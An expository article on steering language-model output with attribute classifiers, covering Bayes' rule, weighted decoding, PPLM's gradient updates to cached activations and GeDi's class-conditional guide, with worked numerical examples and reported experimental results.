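# Steering text generation with attribute classifiers: PPLM, GeDi and the weight on the classifier

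## How Bayes' rule turns a classifier into a steering device

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, or *attribute*, such as a positive tone, a particular topic or the absence of insults. One family of methods leaves the language model (the *base model*) unchanged and adds an *attribute classifier*, a second model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to have the attribute. At each step, the method combines the two models' probabilities to favor words that are both plausible and likely to give the text the attribute. Two well-known examples, PPLM (2019) and GeDi (2020), start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula relating the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A.

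### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far, the *prefix*, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the *logits*, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the sampling temperature, usually 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 2.3 above another's is about ten times as probable. Lowering the temperature increases the effect of these differences, and raising it reduces their effect.

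The program then picks a token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate the loop with the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Adding "all" to the prefix raises the probability of "the" to 0.77. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text, p(x), is the product of these step-by-step probabilities.

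There are several ways to pick the next token. Suppose the prefix is "The film was" and only four words can follow: "long" with probability 0.50, "good" with 0.30, "dull" with 0.15 and "superb" with 0.05. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "long". Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) note in *CTRL* that greedy decoding makes even large, well-trained models repeat phrases and sentences. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "superb" turns up one time in twenty. Top-k sampling is a compromise that keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. With k = 2, "long" has probability 0.625 and "good" has 0.375.

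Researchers use two quantities to describe what steering does to these probabilities. The first, perplexity, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, present perplexity as the standard way to evaluate a language model without building an application around it. The lower the perplexity on unseen human text, the better the model. Steering experiments instead use a language model to score the steered text, and treat low perplexity as a rough substitute for a human reader's judgment that the text is fluent. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, scored the last lines of Shakespeare's sonnets this way and got an average perplexity of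 334, against 44 for lines by GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Shakespeare's lines scored worse because his English differs from the English that the scoring model learned.

The second quantity, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If p is the base model's distribution over the next token and q the steered one, then

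KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ q(i) log [q(i) / p(i)]

KL(q‖p) is zero when q and p are identical and grows as q favours tokens that are rare under p. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It generally differs from KL(p‖q).

### From p(x) to p(x|a)

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced PPLM, describes the problem using two probabilities. A language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. The user wants p(x|a), the probability of x given that the text has attribute a.

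The crudest way to sample from p(x|a) is rejection sampling, which lets the base model write freely and discards every text without the attribute. Yang and Klein point out that this can be impractically slow. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, the base model must write about a thousand texts for each one the user keeps.

Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. The probability that a text is x *and* has attribute a equals p(x) × p(a|x), and it also equals p(a) × p(x|a). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(a) gives

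p(x|a) = p(x) p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator, p(a), is the share of all the base model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result, and the rule shortens to p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". The base model supplies p(x) and a classifier estimates p(a|x), so the two models can be trained separately.

Nobody can list every possible text and weigh them all, so the practical version applies the same rule to one token at a time, with the prefix held fixed:

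p(next token | prefix, a) ∝ p(next token | prefix) × p(a | prefix and next token)

For each candidate token, the program multiplies the base model's probability by the classifier's verdict on the prefix with that token attached. Then it divides by the total. Take "The film was" again, with "positive" as the attribute:

| Next word | Base model | Classifier: "positive" | Product | After Bayes' rule |
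|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.459 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2400 | 0.440 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.014 |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.087 |

The products add up to 0.545, which is the probability, before the next word is chosen, that the text will be positive. Words with classifier scores above 0.545 become more likely, and those with lower scores become less likely. The probability of "dull" falls to less than a tenth of its old value, that of "superb" rises by a factor of 1.74, and that of "long", whose score is close to 0.545, hardly changes.

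The classifier changes the distribution less than a user might expect. "Long" is still slightly more probable than "good", so greedy decoding would write the same word with or without the classifier. Methods that steer more strongly raise the classifier's probability to a power before multiplying. The KL divergence of the steered distribution from the base model's is about 0.145 nats, and about 0.258 nats in the other direction. Perplexity barely changes. Scored by the base model and averaged logarithmically over the four words, it goes from 3.13 to 3.11, because most of the probability that "dull" loses goes to "good", a more common word. A steered model can therefore behave quite differently from its base without its text becoming less predictable.

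Repeating the step at every token recovers the formula for the whole text. In full, each step multiplies the base probability by p(a | prefix and next token) and divides by p(a | prefix). When the steps are multiplied together, the numerator of each cancels the denominator of the next, leaving p(x) p(a|x) / p(a). The cancellation requires the classifier's probability for an unfinished text to be the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute if the base model continues it. A classifier trained only on complete film reviews may not estimate this accurately after three words.

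### Translation, poems and pictures

Researchers were multiplying the probabilities from a language model and a second model that works backwards long before PPLM. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) assumed that a French sentence had been generated from an unseen English one, and searched for the English sentence that best accounted for it. Following Bayes' rule, they multiplied the probability of the English sentence on its own by the probability of the French given the English. The French sentence plays the same role as the attribute in steering. This is called the "noisy channel" approach, after Claude Shannon's theory of recovering a message from a garbled signal.

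Separating the two factors was useful because estimating the first requires only English text, while estimating the second requires pairs of translated sentences, which are scarcer. Brown and colleagues also tested the first factor alone. They scrambled the words of 38 short English sentences and had a simple language model rank the possible orders. The top-ranked order matched the original for 24 sentences and preserved the meaning for 8 more.

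Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, rebuilt the approach with neural networks. Their backward model had to score each candidate word separately, which took a lot of computation, and steering would later have the same problem. They also gave each factor its own weight, tuned on held-out data, although Bayes' rule weights the factors equally. Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, used ordinary translation models for both directions and gained up to 3.2 points over direct translation on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Their backward model was trained on complete sentences but had to score incomplete ones. It still worked, but the gain was much larger when more of the sentence was available, which is some evidence that the worry about three-word film reviews is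 justified.

A separate line of work, *weighted decoding*, got to nearly the same place without Bayes' rule. It adds a bonus or a penalty to each candidate's log-probability:

score(word) = log p(word | prefix) + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(word)

Each fᵢ is a feature of the word, and each wᵢ is a chosen weight. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the only feature is log p(a | prefix and word) and its weight is 1, this is Bayes' rule. Early features were cruder. In *Hafez*, a poetry generator built by Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), users moved sliders for features such as sentiment, cursing and alliteration, most of which looked words up in prepared lists. A word the user requested got a bonus of 5, which multiplies its probability by about 148 before rescaling. In 71% of 62 trials, users rated at least one adjusted poem above the default, though some of that result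 is luck because they had at least five adjusted poems to choose from. Other judges compared the default with the reported best poem and agreed with the original ranking 72% of the time.

*Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) replaced the word lists with four trained classifiers, or discriminators, one each for unnatural repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. The system learned how much weight to give each classifier by comparing its own continuations with human ones. Most of the classifiers were trained on unfinished text because they would have to score unfinished text during generation. Changing the decoding rule alone produced a modest gain. On passages from novels, human judges preferred the result to the base model's text in 47% of comparisons and disliked it in 32%.

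By 2019 it was clear that too large a weight ruins the text. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, gave a chatbot a weighted bonus for rare words and had it answer someone who was studying law. With a weight of 0 the bot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At 3 it added a sensible follow-up question. At 7 the grammar broke down, and at 10 the bot produced a string of rare words from several languages. The weight at which the text broke down differed between examples, so no single weight was safe for all of them. Scoring words one by one had another weakness. A penalty on question words, meant to stop the bot asking questions, also discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". A classifier that reads the whole prefix can in principle tell such statements from questions.

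The "plug and play" in PPLM's name comes from image generation. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) combined an image generator with a replaceable classifier through the same formula, p(x) p(y|x), where y is the class of image x. Replacing the classifier lets the same generator produce a different class of image. Nguyen and colleagues explained that the p(x) factor is necessary because a search that follows the classifier alone tends to find "fooling" examples, images that mean nothing to a person but that the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence. Text has the same problem. In the four-word example, the classifier alone would rank "superb" first, and it might well still do so after "The film was superb superb".

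### Training the attribute into the model

The alternative is to learn p(x|a) directly. Keskar and colleagues did this with CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained on 140 GB of text. They began each training sequence with a label, or *control code*, that named its source, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular forum. The model learned to predict each token from the code and the preceding tokens. To generate text, the user supplies a code, and no classifier is needed. Given the prompt "A knife", the model writes about a scream and a weeping spider with the horror code, and about a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0 with the reviews code. Language models of this kind are called *class-conditional*.

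CTRL's text is good, as Dathathri and colleagues concede, because the model was trained to match exactly the distribution the user wants. But somebody has to choose the list of codes before training. CTRL had around fifty, and training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. Users have some flexibility, since they can combine codes in new ways and use invented web addresses to specify topics and dates. But an attribute that isn't reflected in the training labels requires more training of the language model, whereas with Bayes' rule it requires only one new classifier.

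See and colleagues had compared training on labels with weighted decoding on their smaller chatbot, and neither was better at everything. When they controlled how rare the words were, training on labels gave sensible replies at every setting but covered a narrower range than weighted decoding. Weighted decoding made replies more relevant to what the other person had just said, which training on labels hardly did.

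Most users now prompt the model instead. Developers train large models further on instructions paired with good responses, so a user can ask for a cheerful review in plain words. Jurafsky and Martin treat prompting as the ordinary way to condition a model's output. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups prompting with classifier steering, as methods that act while the model generates text, and places CTRL among methods that act during training. Unlike classifier steering, however, a prompt has no number that sets how strongly the attribute should count.

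## PPLM: pushing the model's activations along the classifier's gradient

PPLM changes the vectors inside the base model from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and uses the attribute classifier to choose the direction of the change. It therefore intervenes earlier than weighted decoding, which rescales the probabilities themselves. Several numerical settings control how strongly the attribute counts. Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters.

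### One generation step

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a *key* and a *value*. To predict the next token, each layer compares the current position with the keys of the earlier tokens to give each one a weight, then uses those weights to average their values. Programs store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token, and Dathathri and colleagues call this store H. The model's predictions depend on the earlier text only through H, so changing H alters later predictions but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

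PPLM writes one token in six steps:

1. The program runs the base model forward on H and the latest token, which gives a distribution over the next token.
2. The attribute model computes log p(a|x), a score for how well the text fits the attribute.
3. A backward pass through both models computes the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which a small change to H raises the score fastest.
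4. The program moves H a short way in that direction, then repeats the first three steps with the changed H. It makes between 3 and 10 such updates.
5. It runs the base model once more with the final H and gets a new distribution, p̃.
6. It blends p̃ with the base model's own distribution p and draws a token from the ten most probable.

Write ΔH for the total change to H, which starts at zero. Each update is then

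ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length (computed separately for each layer) and α is the step size. The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the size of the update. With γ = 0, a steeper gradient produces a larger update. With γ = 1, the value Dathathri and colleagues chose for sentiment, every update has length α.

For topics, PPLM set γ to 1.5 and divided the gradient by the largest gradient length so far in the passage instead of the current one. This makes the updates smaller where a topic word is unlikely, since a text about science needs a scientific word only now and then. Topic-controlled text was also more fluent when PPLM changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens. For sentiment, it changed the whole history. The program carries the changed vectors forward to the next step, so PPLM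 revises the vectors for the same stretch of text several times as the passage grows.

### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

Any attribute model will do if it has a gradient. The simplest one Dathathri and colleagues tried is a list of words for a topic, such as "atom", "data" and "microscope" for science. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability of the listed words:

log p(a|x) = log Σᵢ p(wᵢ | prefix)

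This requires no training. It is only a stand-in for p(a|x) in Bayes' rule, because it measures the chance that the *next token* is on the list, not the chance that the text is about science.

The formula also gives more weight to the listed words that are already more probable. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual words, and each word's weight is its share of the list's total probability. If "data" has a probability of 0.009, "microscope" has 0.001, and the other words' probabilities are negligible, "data" gets nine-tenths of the weight.

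Changing the activations H has the advantage of making related words more likely, as well as those on the list. Rescaling the output can do this only for the listed words. In one science sample that began "The issue focused", "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

Sentiment is hard to capture in a word list, so PPLM uses a trained single-layer classifier as the attribute model for it. The classifier averages the vectors that GPT-2's last layer computes for the tokens so far, and derives a score for each class from that average. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The classifier has 1,025 parameters for each of the five classes, or about 5,000 in total.

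This classifier has to score the prefix with the next token attached, but the program has not picked that token yet. Picking one would block the gradient, because the choice jumps from one vocabulary item to another. PPLM instead attaches a soft token, which is the average of all the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the model's input), weighted by their current probabilities. After "The film was", in the four-word example, the soft token would be 0.50 of "long", 0.30 of "good", 0.15 of "dull" and 0.05 of "superb". A small change to H shifts these proportions smoothly, so the gradient can pass through.

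The soft token is a blend that never occurs in real text, and the classifier's score for the blend generally differs from the average of its scores for the four words. Dathathri and colleagues accepted this bias because the alternatives they considered would have converged more slowly. Their method also extends only one token ahead, although the classifier was trained on whole sentences.

### Keeping the text fluent

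Following the classifier's gradient alone would produce "fooling" examples in text, as it does in images. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an article by the same researchers, gives "great great great great great" as an example of text optimized only for positivity. PPLM therefore also uses the base model at two points.

PPLM's updates include a penalty that discourages moving the next-token probabilities far from the base model's. Before taking the gradient, the program subtracts a penalty from the attribute score equal to 0.01 times the KL divergence between the steered and base distributions. Dathathri and colleagues found that 0.01 worked well across their tasks.

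The other comes after the updates, when the program blends the two distributions by a weighted geometric mean:

final distribution ∝ p̃^γ_gm × p^(1 − γ_gm)

With γ_gm = 1 the result is the steered distribution p̃, and with γ_gm = 0 it is the base model's distribution p. Values from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. The blend is equivalent to p × (p̃/p)^γ_gm, so it shrinks the change in each token's probability. At γ_gm = 0.9, a token that the updates made ten times as probable becomes about eight times as probable, before rescaling.

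That is a mild restraint. If the updates raise a token's probability from one in a million to 0.3, its final probability at γ_gm = 0.9 is still at least 0.085, so the model can easily sample a badly misplaced word. The KL penalty and a small step size are the main safeguards against such jumps.

PPLM can also use the attribute model a second time, to choose among finished texts. It generates ten passages, discards those that repeat themselves too much, and keeps the ones with the highest attribute scores.

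### Strength without an exponent

Dathathri and colleagues motivate PPLM with the product p(x) p(a|x), but PPLM never computes this product. Unlike weighted decoding, it has no setting that reproduces Bayes' rule. Its control strength depends on the step size α, the number of updates and γ_gm. A step size of zero gives the base model, but no other value has a probabilistic meaning. γ_gm is the only exponent, and it applies to the ratio of the steered distribution to the base distribution, not to the classifier's probability.

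PPLM is linked to Bayes' rule by analogy with a sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. This algorithm draws samples from a distribution by moving along the gradient of its log-probability, adding random noise, and then accepting or rejecting the move with a test that corrects the remaining error. Uber describes PPLM as an approximate version of this algorithm, with important differences. PPLM's update formula includes the gradient but omits the noise and the test, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. PPLM therefore pushes text toward the attribute but doesn't guarantee that the results follow p(x|a).

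Such shortcuts may worsen the output. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) compared other text samplers modeled on Langevin's method, which do not converge to the intended distribution, with new ones that do. The new samplers generally did better on both fluency and control.

Users have to find a good step size, α, by trial and error. Dathathri and colleagues show how passages that open with "The potato" change as they increase α with the science list. At 0.001 the passage describes a food plant in the style of an encyclopedia. At 0.01 it cites researchers from Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discusses electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05 it breaks down into repeating the word "experiment". These are single samples, but the most scientific passage and the useless one are only 0.01 apart in α.

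The value of α at which the text collapses also varies. Other samples for the same opening and list collapsed at 0.03, which the researchers prevented by stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens. When the opening was unrelated to the topic, they had to raise α to two or three times its usual value of 0.01. They call the resulting texts fluent and sensible, but that description is too generous for some of them. One about pizza, steered toward space, ends with "space listings on the space site space.space".

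### Topic and sentiment results

Dathathri and colleagues compared four ways of generating text to separate the effects of PPLM's gradient updates and reranking: the base model alone, the base model with reranking (choosing the best of ten texts by attribute score), gradient updates without reranking, and both together. For topics, each method generated 420 texts, covering seven topics and 20 neutral openings such as "In summary". For sentiment, each generated 90 texts from 15 openings such as "The chicken". Annotators compared the texts in pairs for topic or sentiment, with three people judging each pair, and rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

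| Method | Topic match | Fluency (topic) | Sentiment match | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

(The paper's prose swaps some of the labels, for instance between the 11.1% and the 15.8%, but its breakdown by topic agrees with the table.)

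For topic control, the gradients account for nearly all of the improvement and reduce fluency slightly. Reranking did poorly partly because of the word list. About one base-model text in nine was on topic, so a batch of ten contained roughly one. The researchers kept three texts from each batch, so even with perfect ranking only about a third of those picks would have been on topic. With the word list, the figure was 15.8%, which suggests that the list is poor at ranking whole texts even though it works as a source of gradients.

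Results also varied a great deal by topic. With gradients and reranking together, 69.4% of the politics texts matched their topic, but only 27.2% of the military ones did.

Gradients did less well on sentiment. Reranking alone matched the target slightly more often than gradients alone, and its texts were far more fluent. Nearly all of the gain from gradients came from positive text, where the match rate rose from 3.7% to 41.5%. GPT-2 already wrote negative text 34.8% of the time, and gradients raised that only to 37.8%. With a third classifier, trained to recognize clickbait, gradients alone lowered the match rate from 36.3% to 33.3%. Gradients and reranking work much better together than either does alone, probably because gradients make good candidates more common and reranking discards the failures.

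The drop in fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 did not show up in perplexity. The base model's texts had an average perplexity of 42.1 under an older model, GPT, and the gradient-steered texts had 41.8.

The match percentages also need careful reading because they come from comparing pairs of texts, so a text's result depends on the one it was paired with. PPLM with reranking scored 51.7% on topics in this experiment, 56.0% when compared with CTRL, and 47.8% when compared with a weighted-decoding baseline. Part of that variation comes from differences in the sets of texts. CTRL, which has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, scored 50.0% on topics. On sentiment, CTRL scored 76.7% and PPLM 70.0%. PPLM's result is strong for a method that uses a classifier of 5,000 parameters and doesn't train the language model.

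In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, some of whom had worked on PPLM, applied it to DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. Annotators judged that PPLM's replies matched the requested style or topic better than those from weighted decoding or plain DialoGPT, and their ratings of how human the replies seemed did not differ significantly. The researchers also varied the step size and the number of updates together, and found that the replies stopped making sense beyond a certain combination. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the right sentiment was smaller for negative replies than for positive ones, perhaps because DialoGPT's makers had filtered offensive content from its training data.

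The main obstacle to using PPLM was speed, because each token needs several forward and backward passes. Generation took 148.5 seconds per token on a single graphics card. Madotto and colleagues therefore used PPLM to generate a set of replies for each attribute and trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to imitate them. An adapter adds less than 1.5% to the model's parameters, and generation with one took 0.123 seconds per token. An independent classifier detected the requested attribute in 70% of the adapters' replies, compared with 50% of PPLM's. However, this method is less plug-and-play than PPLM because every new attribute again requires training.

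### Reproducing PPLM

*PPLM Revisited*, a 2022 reproduction in the ICLR Blog Track, reported less encouraging results. It first tested the prompt "The potato" with the military word list. With the settings supplied in the code, one of three texts contained a military word, and that text seemed to be about cooking. After tuning, all three texts contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes.

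Some of this may come from the software. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn on their code page that the models in its main directory differ from those in the paper, and that the best settings for them differ from the paper's by roughly a factor of five. Anyone who uses the paper's settings with the default models is testing a badly tuned PPLM, and this may have happened in later work that uses PPLM as a baseline.

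The reproduction then tried 400 random combinations of four settings: the step size, the weight of the KL penalty, γ_gm, and the number of tokens after which the updates stop. For each combination, PPLM wrote five short texts for each of 31 prompt and word-list pairs. Higher values of all four settings went with lower perplexity, but a lower step size and a lower γ_gm went with more varied wording. Repetition is the likely reason for this conflict, since a passage that repeats "experiment" forty times is very easy to predict. Strong steering can therefore improve perplexity while ruining the text.

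Word lists also worked poorly for steering text toward a narrow subject. The researchers took 50 words from a machine-learning glossary and ran PPLM with no prompt. The texts were vaguely technical but not about machine learning. When they dropped the list and prompted the model with "The model is trained on the Iris dataset", it wrote about machine learning. Similarly, a list of question words produced no questions, while the prompt "What", with a question mark as the only listed item, produced good ones. The researchers compared these texts informally, by reading a few examples, but the differences were plain.

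One cause is the bias toward common words in the word-list formula. PPLM kept steering toward "feature" and "dataset", the most common words in the glossary list. To check, the researchers made a list of "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the resulting texts were about sport. They then multiplied each word's probability by a weight of its own, with larger weights for rarer words:

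log p(a|x) = log Σᵢ vᵢ p(wᵢ | prefix)

This moved the texts toward technical subjects, at the cost of another set of numbers to choose.

A last experiment used the most common English words as the list, to make text easier to read. With a list of 1,000 words, the share of listed words in the text rose from 61% to 79%. The new texts scored as easier on two standard readability formulas but harder on two others, so the list was a poor description of simple writing. With a large step size, sentences also began to appear without initial capitals, because the list contained only lowercase words.

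### Optimizing against the classifier alone

PPLM combines the classifier's gradient with fluency terms, so it is hard to tell how much the gradient could do alone. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied that question in a different kind of system. Their encoder compresses a restaurant review into a code of 128 numbers, with 32 each for sentiment, the writer's gender, the cuisine and the grammatical tense. A small classifier predicts each attribute from its part of the code. Another component feeds the code into the layers of a language model, which is trained to reconstruct the review.

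To produce a new review with chosen attributes, the system needs a suitable code. Bing and Shao adjusted a code by gradient steps until the classifiers predicted the desired attributes, but the generated text did not have them. On the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, independent classifiers found the right attributes 43.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing. Some of the output repeated a word, as in "class class class", and some was ordinary prose on unrelated subjects.

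The optimized codes lay three to seven times farther from the codes of real reviews than working codes did. Nothing like them had appeared in the language model's training. When Bing and Shao added a penalty for leaving the range of real codes, accuracy rose to 57.4% and perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. Replacing the gradient search with a small network that predicts the average code of real reviews with the chosen attributes raised accuracy further, to 67.7%.

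Bing and Shao's experiment provides evidence about the classifier's gradient but does not test PPLM directly. Their search produces one code for the whole text, starts from the classifier's own weights, and cannot include a term for the fluency of the next word. PPLM instead starts from the activations of real text, takes a few small steps at every token, and compares its next-word probabilities with the base model's each time. The experiment does support the reasoning behind these precautions, which is that a classifier is reliable only near its training data and an unrestrained search soon leaves that region.

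But these precautions may not be enough for harder tasks. Bing and Shao also quote results for PPLM itself from a 2024 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, in which the text must have the same four attributes at once. On GPT-2 medium, PPLM scored 42.5% in one version of the test and 40.6% in another, no better than guessing, while CTRL scored 68.3% and 65.3%. Because PPLM is sensitive to its settings, it is hard to know whether better tuning would have helped.

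### Later work on activations

Researchers still steer models through their activations, but no longer with PPLM's exact method. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) also follows a classifier's gradient, using newer models of 3 to 7 billion parameters such as Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Its classifier has two hidden layers and covers several attributes at once, for example six tones of conversation. The researchers found that many small steps improve control, while repeated large ones degrade the text. To set the strength, they search for the largest value at which another language model still rates the output as coherent. This automatic search replaces the user's trial and error, but the right strength still can't be known in advance.

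Most current methods avoid computing gradients during generation. The approach that *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev and Pham, 2026) describes as standard takes the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the attribute, and adds it to the activations during generation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) changes the same stored keys and values as PPLM, but only once, after the model has processed the prompt, and with a precomputed vector, so steering adds almost no computation per token.

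## GeDi: classifying every next token with two language models

GeDi (pronounced "Jedi"), short for "generative discriminator", steers text by weighted decoding. Unlike PPLM, it does not change the base model's activations. Its main advance is a computationally efficient way to classify every token in the vocabulary at once. A team at Salesforce developed GeDi and first described it in a preprint, *GeDi* (2020). In the published version, *GeDi* (2021), Krause, Gotmare and colleagues simplified the formulas and ran new experiments.

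### Two passes instead of fifty thousand

To steer with an ordinary classifier, a program has to run it on the prefix with each candidate token appended. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so classifying all of them takes 50,257 passes for every token generated. Considering only the most probable candidates reduces the number of passes, but each candidate still needs its own.

A class-conditional language model, such as CTRL, can do the same job in two passes. It gives the probability of a text under a given label, so it can classify the text by which label makes it more probable. *GeDi*, by the same Salesforce team, illustrates this with the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" The model's average negative log-probability per token is 2.4 with a positive label in front and 2.9 with a negative one. If both labels are equally common, positive is the more likely label by Bayes' rule.

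The saving comes from the output layer. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token in a single pass, while a classifier gives one number for one text. Call the small class-conditional model the *guide*, the wanted label a and the unwanted label ā. The program runs the guide on the prefix once with each label, and then computes for every token

p(a | prefix, token) = P(prefix, token | a) / [P(prefix, token | a) + P(prefix, token | ā)]

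Each term on the right is the product P(prefix | a) × P(token | prefix, a). The program computed the first factor in earlier steps, and the new pass gives the second for every token in the vocabulary. The rest is simple arithmetic on two lists of numbers, which takes far less time than a pass through a deep network.

### One step with numbers

Krause and colleagues illustrate the step with the prefix "The party was" and a guide trained on film reviews. This table uses their probabilities for the guide and invented ones for the base model, which assume that only these four words can follow the prefix. The example also assumes that the prefix is equally probable under both labels.

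| Next word | Base model | Guide, positive label | Guide, negative label | p(positive) | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.534 |
| awful | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| amazing | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.385 |
| cinematic | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.021 |

The word "cinematic" shows why the program needs both labels. The guide learned from film reviews, so if it generated text itself with the positive label, it would produce "cinematic" more often than any other word in the table. But the word is just as probable under the negative label, so its class probability is 0.5, the same as for "okay". Patterns that positive and negative reviews share cancel out and only the difference between them affects the base model, so a guide trained on film reviews can steer a novel.

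The cancellation removes only what the two labels have in common, so it doesn't correct for words that carry a different sentiment in film reviews than elsewhere. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot but not for a car's brakes, and a guide trained only on film reviews may favor the word in texts where it conveys the wrong sentiment.

### Correcting for length

In long texts, this calculation no longer helps choose the next token, because small differences between the labels add up until the class probability is close to 0 or 1 for every candidate. Suppose the text has 99 tokens so far, and each has been more probable under the positive label by 0.5 nats on average, as in Salesforce's example. The odds in favor of positive are then e^49.5, or about 3 × 10²¹ to one. The word "awful" reduces those odds ninefold and "amazing" raises them ninefold, so both words get a class probability of practically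 1. In practice, Krause and colleagues found that late in a text, the classifier gave all candidates a probability of 0 or 1.

Their remedy is to average over the length of the text. The preprint's formula is

p(a | x₁…x_t) = π_a P(x₁…x_t | a)^(α/t) / Σ_c π_c P(x₁…x_t | c)^(α/t)

Here t is the number of tokens, including the candidate, and the sum runs over both labels. The scale α sets how sharply the classifier responds to the evidence. The prior π_c is the assumed share of texts in class c, computed from a bias b_c as exp(b_c) / Σ exp(b_c′). The formula is simpler when written as log odds:

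log odds of a = α × (average advantage of a per token, in nats) + b_a − b_ā

The published version sets α to 1 and drops the priors, since Krause and colleagues trained the guide on equal numbers of texts from each class. With those values, after 99 positive tokens, "awful" gets a class probability of 0.616 and "amazing" gets 0.626, so the classifier again separates the two words, but only slightly. Each new token counts for 1/t of the average, so the gap between two words' class probabilities shrinks as the text grows. This is one reason GeDi raises the class probability to a power as high as 30.

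### Weighting and filtering

GeDi uses the class probabilities twice. It first weights the base model's distribution:

steered probability ∝ p_LM(token | prefix) × p(a | prefix, token)^ω

Then it deletes tokens that fit the attribute poorly. The filter in the *GeDi* preprint works as follows:

1. The program sorts all tokens by class probability, highest first.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the tokens' steered probabilities, and stops when the total reaches a threshold ρ. It keeps the tokens it has passed.
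3. It also keeps every token whose class probability is above a second threshold, τ, since there is no reason to delete a word that clearly fits.
4. It sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The preprint's defaults are ω = 30, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, so the filter can delete up to 80% of the steered probability. In the party example, even with ω = 1, "amazing" is first in the list, with a steered probability of 0.385. Because this exceeds 0.2, the filter deletes the other three words, including the harmless "okay". Weighting alone would have kept "okay" as the most probable word.

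The team chose these values by "eyeballing" generated text and checking it with a separate classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. There is no theoretical reason to prefer 30. The published version has no τ and redefines ρ as the share of probability that the filter may delete, so its ρ = 0.8 corresponds to the preprint's 0.2. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30 and ρ = 0.7 for sentiment, and ω = 150 and ρ = 0.8 for topics.

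They also tested weighting and filtering separately on sentiment, adjusting the settings to keep perplexity about the same. With both together, the RoBERTa classifier found the requested sentiment in 96% of texts. (The table of results gives ω as 20 for this run, but the list of settings gives 30.) Filtering alone reached 95%, while weighting alone needed an exponent of 600 to reach 86%.

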